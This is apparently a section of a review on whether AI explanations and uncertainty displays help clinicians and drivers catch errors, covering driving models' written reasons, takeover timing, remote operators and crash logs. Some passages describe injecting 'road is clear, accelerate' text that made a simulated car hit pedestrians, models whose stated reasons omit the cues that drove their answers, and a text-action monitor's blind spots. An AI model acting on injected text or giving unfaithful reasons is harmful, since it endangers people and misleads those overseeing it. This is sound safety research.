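Displaying uncertainty has had mixed effects on clinicians. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images, first without AI, then with a suggested diagnosis, then with probabilities added, and finally with the tumour's suspected location added. When the highest probability was below 90 per cent, the clinicians agreed less with the suggestion and took longer than when they saw no probability. When it was 90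 per cent or more, their accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, perhaps because they relied too much on the AI. Since everyone saw the displays in the same order, practice or tiredness may explain part of these changes.

Many studies measure people's confidence or trust, which are poor substitutes for measuring whether they catch errors. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding an uncertainty display lowered the confidence of 16 hospital staff. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians trusted the AI more with such a display and reviewed its work in 39 seconds instead of 45. These results don't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong outputs. Showing that the AI is uncertain also helps little if people struggle with the same cases as the AI, a problem *Referential Uncertainty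 in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports from earlier research.

Uncertainty displays cannot flag confident errors, which are wrong outputs with a high stated certainty. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine blood cell images, each with the model's classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers then showed the experts which parts of each image had caused the uncertainty. This tended to lower their confidence in wrong classifications with high uncertainty. For wrong classifications with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in four responses. The study is tiny, but the problem is general, because a display based on the model's uncertainty has nothing to show when that uncertainty is low.

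### A standing statement of limits

A statement of where the system tends to fail, provided before any particular case arises, lets people prepare for some of the errors it makes with high confidence. The EU's AI Act already requires much of this information in the instructions for high-risk systems.

The statement should report performance separately for each disease and patient group, since an overall figure can hide a group for which the system works badly. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* also recommends that studies report confidence intervals, how often outputs are uncertain, and whether predicted probabilities match outcomes. Confidence intervals matter because subgroups are often small. If a model is right about 18 of 20 patients under 25, its measured accuracy is 90 per cent, but its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from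 70 to 97 per cent. With 900 right out of 1,000, the range is only 88 to 92 per cent.

The conditions of use are the patients, staff and equipment that the tests covered. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe how much these conditions can affect results. Across 12 English hospitals, AI assistance raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 48.4 to 56.6 per cent. Another trial, in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer, found an average of 0.64 adenomas per examination with or without AI. A tool for stomach tumours cut the miss rate from 27.3 to 6.1 per cent at a single centre, but a later trial of AI assistance with 29,514 people at 24 hospitals found no significant improvement in detection. The conditions of use also include input quality,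 and *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* suggests an indicator that could take account of how fast the examiner moves the endoscope and how long the inspection lasts.

An explanation should describe known types of failure specifically enough for people to act on them. The Mount Sinai model that had learned to recognise an X-ray machine would need a warning against using it on images from other machines. The explanation for the pneumonia model should list the kinds of pneumonia the model tends to miss, since Greengrass warns clinicians not to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is healthy.

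In the driving case, the car's software has no low probability to display because it hasn't detected a pedestrian at all. If the manufacturer knows that the system sometimes misses people crossing unlit roads, it can tell drivers beforehand that the car may not warn them there. That gives drivers a reason to watch such roads closely, though it can't reveal when a failure is happening. The statement can list only known failures, so the manufacturer has to revise it whenever investigators find another.

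## Reasons in words written by the system itself

A driving system can write "slow down for the red traffic light" as it brakes, and a diagnostic system can print a paragraph of findings above its diagnosis. People can read these reasons without the statistical training that Shapley shares or prediction sets require, but the reasons may not faithfully describe how the system reached its decision.

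In automated driving, the software that writes reasons is usually a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then produces text about the scene along with a trajectory, a series of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds. Nvidia's Alpamayo writes a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". ORION, a research model, answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, found that text is still the most common form of reasoning in such systems, though some now use generated images of the future scene or internal states that people cannot read.

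### How the text can relate to the action

The text may help to produce the action. Alpamayo writes its sentence first, and the component that draws the trajectory reads both the sentence and the camera data. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write this as two steps:

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x)

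Here x is everything the model receives, c is the text and a is the trajectory. The model draws the text from a probability distribution that depends on the input, then draws the trajectory from one that depends on both the input and the text. Because the second step also depends on the input, training can produce a model that computes the trajectory from the camera data without using the text.

A system's text and its action can also share a cause without affecting each other. A visible pedestrian could lead one part of a model to write "pedestrian" and another part to brake. The text would usually match the action, but the model would still brake if the word were deleted.

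A model may instead write the text after the decision, as a post hoc explanation of what it or another program decided. Tang and colleagues warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

Training can widen the gap between text and action. Developers often improve these models by rewarding good trajectories, which does not improve the text. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which such training often improved the driving while the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

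### Changing the reason

The most direct test is to replace the text while keeping the camera images fixed, and see whether the trajectory changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLADriveBench* with ORION and two versions of Alpamayo in a driving simulator. To check the procedure, they first replaced each model's text with an identical copy, and the trajectories did not change at all.

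ORION responded to its text but not to the text's meaning. The researchers took a text that ORION had written, and that had made it brake, and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 81.9 per cent of steps, and the average reduction was 0.44 metres. The same words in random order had almost the same effect. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the average reduction, to 0.85 metres. An instruction to accelerate was the only text written by the researchers that made ORION brake more than usual.

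Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of a sentence. On an empty road, a sentence about braking for a car shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, and a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The braking effect accumulated as the car kept replanning, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it otherwise would have.

This influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear and Alpamayo should accelerate. The car always stopped without that text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three out of four. It still stopped every time for a stationary car blocking the lane, perhaps because that was much easier to see.

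On another empty route, Alpamayo got stuck in all four runs while its text described speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers replaced this text with the sentence about accelerating, it completed every run. The imaginary obstacles had probably been its reason for stopping, so an explanation can accurately give the model's reason for acting even when it describes the road incorrectly. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real footage, and the model may have perceived the simulated images less accurately, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds.

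Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on recordings of real driving. Since any new wording might disturb a model, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of an edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If reversing the stated decision shifts the path by 0.9 metres and rewording it shifts the path by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning accounts for the remaining 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path shifted when they blanked the cameras.

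Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's written reason moved its path by 0.64 metres, about 19 per cent of the effect of blanking its cameras. Deleting the reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo therefore seems able to drive without a written reason, although a wrong one can push it off course. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally had more effect than changing its meaning. Reversing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than rewording it.

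Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasons and actions as weak, while Nguyen and colleagues describe it as strong in Alpamayo 1.5. Much of this disagreement comes from the standard of comparison. Blanking the cameras is an extreme intervention, and the edit that had a fifth of that effect still moved the end of the planned path by about two metres. Both studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the content of its text and that ORION mostly does not.

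### Changing the scene

If a model's stated reason for steering right is a stopped truck, removing the truck from the images should change that reason. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models had named, along with the objects' shadows and reflections, and reran the models. The new texts no longer mentioned the erased objects, which is encouraging evidence that the reasons depend on what the cameras show.

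The trajectories did not always follow the new texts. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would steer right around a truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would steer left because of another vehicle, but its path hardly changed. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

The opposite failure also occurs. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which small changes to the images altered the actions of the older version, Alpamayo-R1, but not its written reasons. Sometimes the change in action was enough to cause a collision.

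### Comparing the reason with the movement

Comparing the text with the planned movement is simpler, because nobody has to alter the model's text or images, but the results are easy to misinterpret. In VLADriveBench, ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its planned speed 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and distance. Alpamayo often did worse, partly because its text still called for slowing down when the car was already moving very slowly. Yet only Alpamayo's text affected the planned movement in a way that depended on the text's meaning. ORION's text also described the road poorly. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, it mentioned the pedestrian only 25 per cent of the time.

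Manalu and colleagues compared the left and right movements that driving models stated in their text with the side on which the planned path ended. AutoVLA's text matched its path in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, about as often as chance would predict. The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the problem, because a path's end point can mislead on a curved road. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane bent right, but the car had moved left within the lane, as its text stated.

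Yu and colleagues accounted for road shape when they examined 150 sentences and their trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators judged a third of the sentences unreliable, usually because the camera images did not support a claim in them. Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 did not match their trajectories. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

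The researchers then built a monitor in which a language model scores how well the sentence matches the planned path, given the path's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. Without the lane information, it caught 18 and raised 15 false alarms. Speed is a problem because Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second, and one of the other judges took 3.75 seconds per plan. The fastest judge took about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms.

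Such a monitor can detect only disagreement between the car's text and its path. If the car in the invented driving case wrote "keep lane, the road is clear" and continued toward the pedestrian, the two would match and the monitor would raise no alarm. The monitor also needs reliable sentences, which people had to select in this study.

Developers can instead train a model to carry out the decision it states. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a driving model that outputs a decision to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, along with a target such as the speed to reach. The researchers trained it on examples of how each permissible decision would look in the same scene. When they forced a different decision on it, the planned trajectory followed the new decision on at least 99 per cent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for an earlier model, MindDrive.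 In one simulated drive, MindDrive's text kept to a slow or moderate speed while its planned trajectory accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian.

Even with Commit2Drive, the car's actual motion differed from its stated decision on 52 per cent of frames, because the car replans before completing any one plan. An investigator who compared the text with a recording of the car's movement would therefore find many mismatches that would not appear if the text were compared with the plans.

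The table shows why agreement and influence need separate tests. The studies measured them in different ways, so the sizes of the figures cannot be compared directly across rows.

| Model | Agreement between text and plan | Effect of changing the text's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | 74–100% on speed | Little or none |
| AutoVLA | 89–93% on left or right | Up to 10% of the effect of blanking the cameras |
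| Alpamayo 1.5 | 13–100% on speed, 46% on left or right | 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras |
| MindDrive | 16.5% on speed | Plan follows a forced decision on 27–30% of frames |
| Commit2Drive | 98.2% on speed | Plan follows a forced decision on at least 99% of frames |

### Reasons supplied by people

The cyclist experiment by Suryana and colleagues tested whether a model responds to reasons people put into its instructions, not the reasons the model itself writes. They used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and two smaller versions of it, with 30 runs for each set of instructions. Without human reasons in the instructions, none of the models ever overtook the cyclist. After the researchers added 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, comfort and obeying the rules, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when they also told it to reason step by step. The smallest model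 still never overtook unless the researchers also told it how to reason.

Most of the experts consulted favoured overtaking despite the double solid lines. The researchers chose the instructions that best reproduced this preference, so the close agreement with experts partly results from that choice. In later runs with an oncoming car, GPT-4.1 was more inclined to overtake when the car would take longer to arrive, as one would hope. But telling it that a passenger was in a hurry made it less inclined to overtake.

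Limiting the length of the explanation also changed the decision. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 overtook in 93 per cent of runs with no length limit, and in none when limited to a few sentences. These figures come from runs in which the instructions required it to compare both options before deciding. A manufacturer that shortened the explanations to suit drivers could therefore change how the car drives.

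In these comparisons of explanation length, the researchers required every explanation to acknowledge that overtaking was illegal, and every one did, whether or not the model chose to overtake. A reader therefore could not learn from that acknowledgement why the model chose as it did. Suryana and colleagues also caution that their results do not show whether the model used the supplied reasons internally.

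### Written rationales in medicine

A medical language model might write that fever and low oxygen suggest pneumonia, when a note saying that a colleague already suspected pneumonia determined its answer. Experiments outside medicine have found such omissions. In a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, cues that language models never mentioned in their reasoning shifted their answers by up to 36 per cent.

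In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) tested language models' explanations of their own answers to medical questions. They used another language model to change individual pieces of information in each question and measured how much the answer depended on each piece. They then compared these effects with what the explanations implied had influenced the answer. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

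In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll and colleagues (2025) altered the text and images in chest X-ray questions given to six models. Accurate answers did not guarantee good explanations, and text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did. A radiologist therefore cannot assume that a fluent description of the lungs came mainly from the X-ray. Both studies used test questions, so they do not show how often such explanations would mislead clinicians treating real patients.

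### What a reader can check

A clinician or crash investigator usually cannot insert new sentences into a model, so they can check a written reason only if it points to something outside the text. On the road, that could be an object marked in the camera image, with its position and the time. In the hospital, it could be a marked area on a scan or a dated entry in the record. A clinician can look up "oxygen 79 per cent at 21:40", but not "the clinical picture suggests infection". If the reason appeals to medical knowledge, it should cite the passage in the guideline or study. The evidence should also be on the same screen as the reason, since participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues were less likely to open all the source documents when they had written reasons to read.

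The stated action has to be equally specific. An investigator can check "slow to 10 kilometres per hour" against the recorded plan, but almost any movement would fit "proceed with caution".

Jain and colleagues went further and used a fixed rule to connect stated facts to actions. A language model fills in a sheet of facts, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. The rule then removes any planned path that contradicts the sheet, so a reviewer can trace every change of path to a particular fact. In one test the rule changed the path in 1,221 frames, but the stated fact matched the simulator in only 40 per cent of them. A reviewer could find the false facts by comparing the sheet with the map. Omissions are harder to find because a missing fact triggers no change, and the model missed about a third of red lights in real images.

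The what-if tests that Freiesleben and colleagues proposed for decision subjects would also let clinicians check a written reason. If the diagnosis stays the same after a clinician corrects the oxygen reading named in the rationale, the diagnosis does not depend on that reading alone, and the clinician needs to look for another cause.

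## Driving: what a person must see to take over, and what must be recorded

A driver approaching a pedestrian can look at the road, glance at a display, and brake or steer, but cannot correct an input and rerun the model, as a clinician might. Whether an explanation helps depends on how many seconds the driver has and whether the car has warned them.

### Who can still intervene

Engineers grade driving automation using levels defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and notice any failure. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions. The driver may look away but, as *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains, must be prepared to respond to a takeover request. Level 4 cars, in the definition that Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) use, operate without human input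 inside a defined area. Many robotaxis are Level 4 and may have nobody at the wheel. A remote operator can help only if there is time to understand the problem, and cannot intervene when a collision is two seconds away.

### Seven seconds

A takeover request comes with a time budget, which is the time left before the car reaches the situation it can't handle. Researchers often set it at seven seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 194 metres in that time.

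Suppose the car gives its reason aloud in a 15-word sentence. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, the sentence lasts 6 seconds, whereas the words "obstacle ahead" take less than a second. In 6 seconds the car covers 167 metres, so a driver who listens to the end has 28 metres left. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would take 48 metres to stop the car, so it would reach the obstacle at about 65 km/h.

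Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers need to take over. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. A 2019 meta-analysis they discuss put the average at 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in the shortest of these times and 550 metres in the longest. Traffic is one cause of the variation. In one experiment, young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Times in real cars can also differ from those in simulators. Four manufacturers' reports on real cars gave an average of only 1.14 seconds.

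An average is a poor basis for a time budget, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and some found that seven seconds left drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. The review proposes a budget that adapts to the driver and the road:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer leaves time to complete the manoeuvre after the driver first touches the pedal or wheel. In the studies compared, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00, for a total of 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 240 metres. A much earlier request can be worse, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, normally gives drivers at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts to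 bring itself to a stop.

Explanations take up some of this time. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) imagines a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or may just be cooperating. The car could check by asking which lane is open, but answering would take attention the driver needs for the manoeuvre. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if its benefit to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. The car could watch the driver instead, but *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are weak signs of a safe takeover.

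A takeover request should therefore state what to do and where the danger is. The system can explain why it reached its limit once the car is safe.

### When the car gives no warning

Drivers start many Level 2 takeovers themselves. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on real roads and examined 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged.

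The danger can continue after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision reached its lowest point in the five seconds after disengagement, not the five seconds before. A display that switches off as soon as the driver touches the brake may therefore do so too early.

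In these recordings the drivers had noticed something that made them act. In a silent failure, the car gives no sign that anything is wrong, and the driver may not notice in time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display could help. They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car and overlaid information on the view ahead, as a head-up display does on a windscreen. Each driver had one of four versions:

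- no added information
- detected objects, marked by labelled boxes in different colours, with blue for pedestrians
- the car's plan, drawn as a green line along its path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping margin
- both the detected objects and the plan

Half of each group drove by day and half at night, and every driver met the same six failures, none of which set off an alarm. Three of the hazards were in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three were harder to anticipate because an advertising board hid a pedestrian, a parked car hid another, and trees and fences hid possible cross-traffic at a junction. Each hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. The only signs of failure on the displays were a missing box around the hazard or a green line drawn straight through it.

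The drivers had practised on one silent failure beforehand, so they knew the car could miss things. After each event they rated how well they had understood the situation, how safe they had felt and how much they trusted the system.

| Comparison | Situation awareness (average 5.2, highest 7) | Trust (average 45.7, highest 91) | Successful takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects, compared with no display | Up 0.61 | No significant change | No significant direct effect |
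| Plan, compared with no display | No significant change | Up 15.5 | No significant direct effect |
| Both, compared with no display | No significant change | Up 20.8 | No significant direct effect |
| Night, compared with day | Down 0.25 | Down 7.6 | Fewer |

Marking the detected objects with boxes raised drivers' awareness most. Adding the car's plan to the boxes lowered awareness by 0.45 points, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered. Drivers who could see the plan trusted the car more than those who could not, but that was hardly a benefit here, because they gave their ratings just after the car had failed.

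Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events counted and did not take over in the other 32. The displays had no significant direct effect on takeovers. Wang and colleagues then looked for an indirect effect, in which a display raises awareness and higher awareness makes a successful takeover more likely. They found a statistically significant indirect effect for all three displays. Its size, which is the product of the strengths of the two links, was 0.43 for the boxes (0.840 × 0.512), 0.33 for the plan and 0.21 for both together. These values are on a statistical scale that doesn't translate directly into a percentage of takeovers.

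The indirect effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may remember having been alert, so success could have raised the awareness ratings rather than awareness leading to success. The plan display also had an estimated direct effect of −0.34, which would cancel its indirect benefit, but this estimate is too uncertain to show that the display did harm. Nor can the study show that the displays are useless, because with only 12 drivers per display it had a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The simulation also paused at each takeover, so the study didn't test whether drivers would have steered or braked well enough to avoid a crash.

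Darkness had a much larger effect than any display. After allowing for other factors, the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night, and drivers took over 0.59 seconds later. Each additional point of awareness was associated with a takeover 0.16 seconds earlier, so the 0.61-point gain from the boxes would correspond to about a tenth of a second. The paper's discussion describes drivers as more aware at night, but its results tables show lower awareness and fewer successful takeovers. Sensors on the drivers' arms and legs detected muscle activity more often at night, so drivers may have been tenser but no more aware of what was on the road.

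In the hypothetical driving case, the pedestrian would have no box because the software has not registered her. The driver would have to look past the boxes around other objects to notice her, and might not see her at all on an unlit road.

### Saying what the car is doing, and why

Spoken explanations involve a similar choice between describing the surroundings and the car's actions. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment with 64 students in a simulator that braked automatically for obstacles. Some students heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both in one sentence, and some heard nothing.

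Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" made the students feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. The combined message produced the safest driving but also made drivers more anxious. These findings are limited, because only one of the six driving measures, road-edge excursions, differed significantly. The car also braked correctly every time, so the experiment did not test whether a reason helps someone notice that the car is wrong.

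People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them react. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a simulator study with 39 drivers. Participants preferred to receive more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards.

More recent experiments have taken place in real traffic, mostly with passengers. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used mixed-reality displays in a moving vehicle. They found that showing passengers what the car perceived, even with no explanation of causes, improved their awareness, trust and sense of safety without adding to their mental load. This agrees with the simulator result for boxes around detected objects, although awareness is easier to maintain for someone who doesn't have to act.

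Displaying the car's plan had less effect on the road than in the simulator. Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort*, gave 16 people two rides each in a commercial driverless taxi and covered the display of the planned path during one ride. Seeing the path did not significantly change their trust or how predictable they found the car, but their trust rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale after the first ride. The sample was small, and the passengers may have paid little attention to the path because they were watching documentaries they expected to be questioned about. The screen might also matter less to people once they have felt how a real car drives.

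In the study by Omeiza and colleagues, passengers became more anxious when specific explanations exposed mistakes in what the car had perceived. In *What did my car say?* (2025), 232 people rated a simulated car's driving lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. A manufacturer that wants contented passengers thus has a reason to hide perception errors, even though they are the most useful thing a display can show a Level 2 driver.

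### What a remote operator can see and do

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help cars that get stuck. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 such staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Nobody can watch 43 cars at once, so staff rely on the cars to send requests for help, and a pedestrian the car has not detected will not trigger a request.

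The staff also have limited control. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), they give advice but do not steer or drive, and only a US team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. The car might send them a question, such as whether a lane is closed. According to Waymo's public descriptions of the service, they can see live pictures from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional image of what its software has detected. The camera pictures are essential because the software's image leaves out whatever it has missed. Comparing the two gives operators a chance to spot errors, as the boxes did for drivers in the simulator, provided that the question doesn't direct their attention elsewhere.

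In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote operations. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of them disclosed how often remote staff step in, and that network delays varied between companies. With a half-second delay, an operator watching a car moving at 50 km/h sees it about 7 metres behind its actual position.

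All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Senator Markey's office said that a recent NTSB investigation into a Waymo incident cast doubt on this. If a car does follow dangerous advice, the remote operator has more influence over the car than the word "advice" suggests, and so needs a better view of the scene.

### What the recording has to contain

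An explanation written after a crash can be as long as investigators like, but it can draw only on what was recorded. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's test car had stored its speed, its braking and its software's changing assessment of the woman with the bicycle.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction yet |
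| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere, and outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, and outside the car's path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, and outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

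Most times the software changed how it labelled her, it then treated her as standing still. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked less than a second after it.

With this record, developers could identify several separate repairs, such as keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes and removing the one-second delay before braking. The NTSB also found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which explains why it never labelled the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. A recording of only speed and braking would have shown a car that hardly slowed and an operator who reacted too late, but none of these software faults, and investigators might have blamed only the operator.

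The law generally requires much less detail. Event data recorders, which many countries require or regulate, store measurements such as speed and braking around a crash. In December 2024 the US regulator adopted a rule that lengthens the recorded period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. Twenty seconds would have covered the car's entire final approach in Tempe, but the rule does not require a recorder to store what the software detected.

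UN Regulation No. 157 requires a second kind of log for the lane-keeping systems it covers. It records when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre, along with the reason for each request and how the driver overrode the system. After a silent failure, the log would show that the system was active and had made no request, which could clear a driver accused of ignoring a warning. It would not help an engineer find out why the software missed the pedestrian, because the regulation does not require a list of detected objects or predicted paths either.

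The entries can also mislead about timing because they give times only to the nearest second. In Tempe, the delayed braking, the alert and the operator's first movement all fell within the last 1.2 seconds. The time a system switches off is a poor measure of when the driver responded, since most drivers in the recordings Wang and Zhou studied had started to brake or steer before then. An investigator needs pedal and steering signals timed by the same clock as the log.

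To judge whether a driver could have noticed a silent failure, investigators would also need video of the road, video of the driver, and a record of what the car displayed at the time. If the car generates written reasons for its actions, the log should keep them, although they may not reflect why it acted.

When a remote operator has helped a car, the log must cover both ends of the connection. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after remote help. Investigators can't tell from the car's movements alone whether the operator misread the pictures, the car sent a misleading question, or the software misapplied a correct answer. They also need the question, the pictures as the operator saw them, the answer, and the time of each. If the operator misread the pictures, the remedy is better training or a better display, while the other two faults require changes to the software.

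## Diagnosis: whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong answer

A clinician who receives a pneumonia alert has more time than a driver, and can read an explanation, examine the patient and order another test before starting treatment. Hospitals rely on clinicians who see the basis for an output to notice when it is wrong, and the FDA's exemption for software whose basis clinicians can review rests on the same assumption. An explanation helps clinicians intervene if those who have it override more wrong outputs without also rejecting more correct ones.

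Many studies report only average accuracy, which can hide a failure to catch wrong answers. Suppose a model judges whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia and is correct for 80 of them. Clinicians accept or override each judgment, so an override fixes the error if the model was wrong and introduces one if it was right.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
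| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs overridden, of 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 80 | 86 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation produces the most correct decisions, but clinicians catch fewer errors with it than with no explanation at all. The reason is visible in the formula for average accuracy:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of outputs that are right, r is the share of right outputs that clinicians accept, and c is the share of wrong outputs that they override. When a is large, r affects the average much more than c does. But a can fall, for example after a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. If the model were right about only 40 patients and r and c stayed the same, clinicians would make 63 correct decisions with the persuasive explanation, 70 with none and 82 with the checkable one.

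Overreliance means following a wrong output. It often results from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it enough. Greengrass distinguishes errors of commission, in which wrong advice displaces a clinician's correct judgement, from errors of omission, in which a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. An explanation attached to an alert can help only with errors of commission, because errors of omission involve no alert to explain.

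Overreliance can be severe even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 per cent when it was wrong, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

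### Reasons from language models

The largest recent trial seems at first to show that explanations solve this problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

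Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model are evidence against this. The table gives ranges because the model's explanation was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

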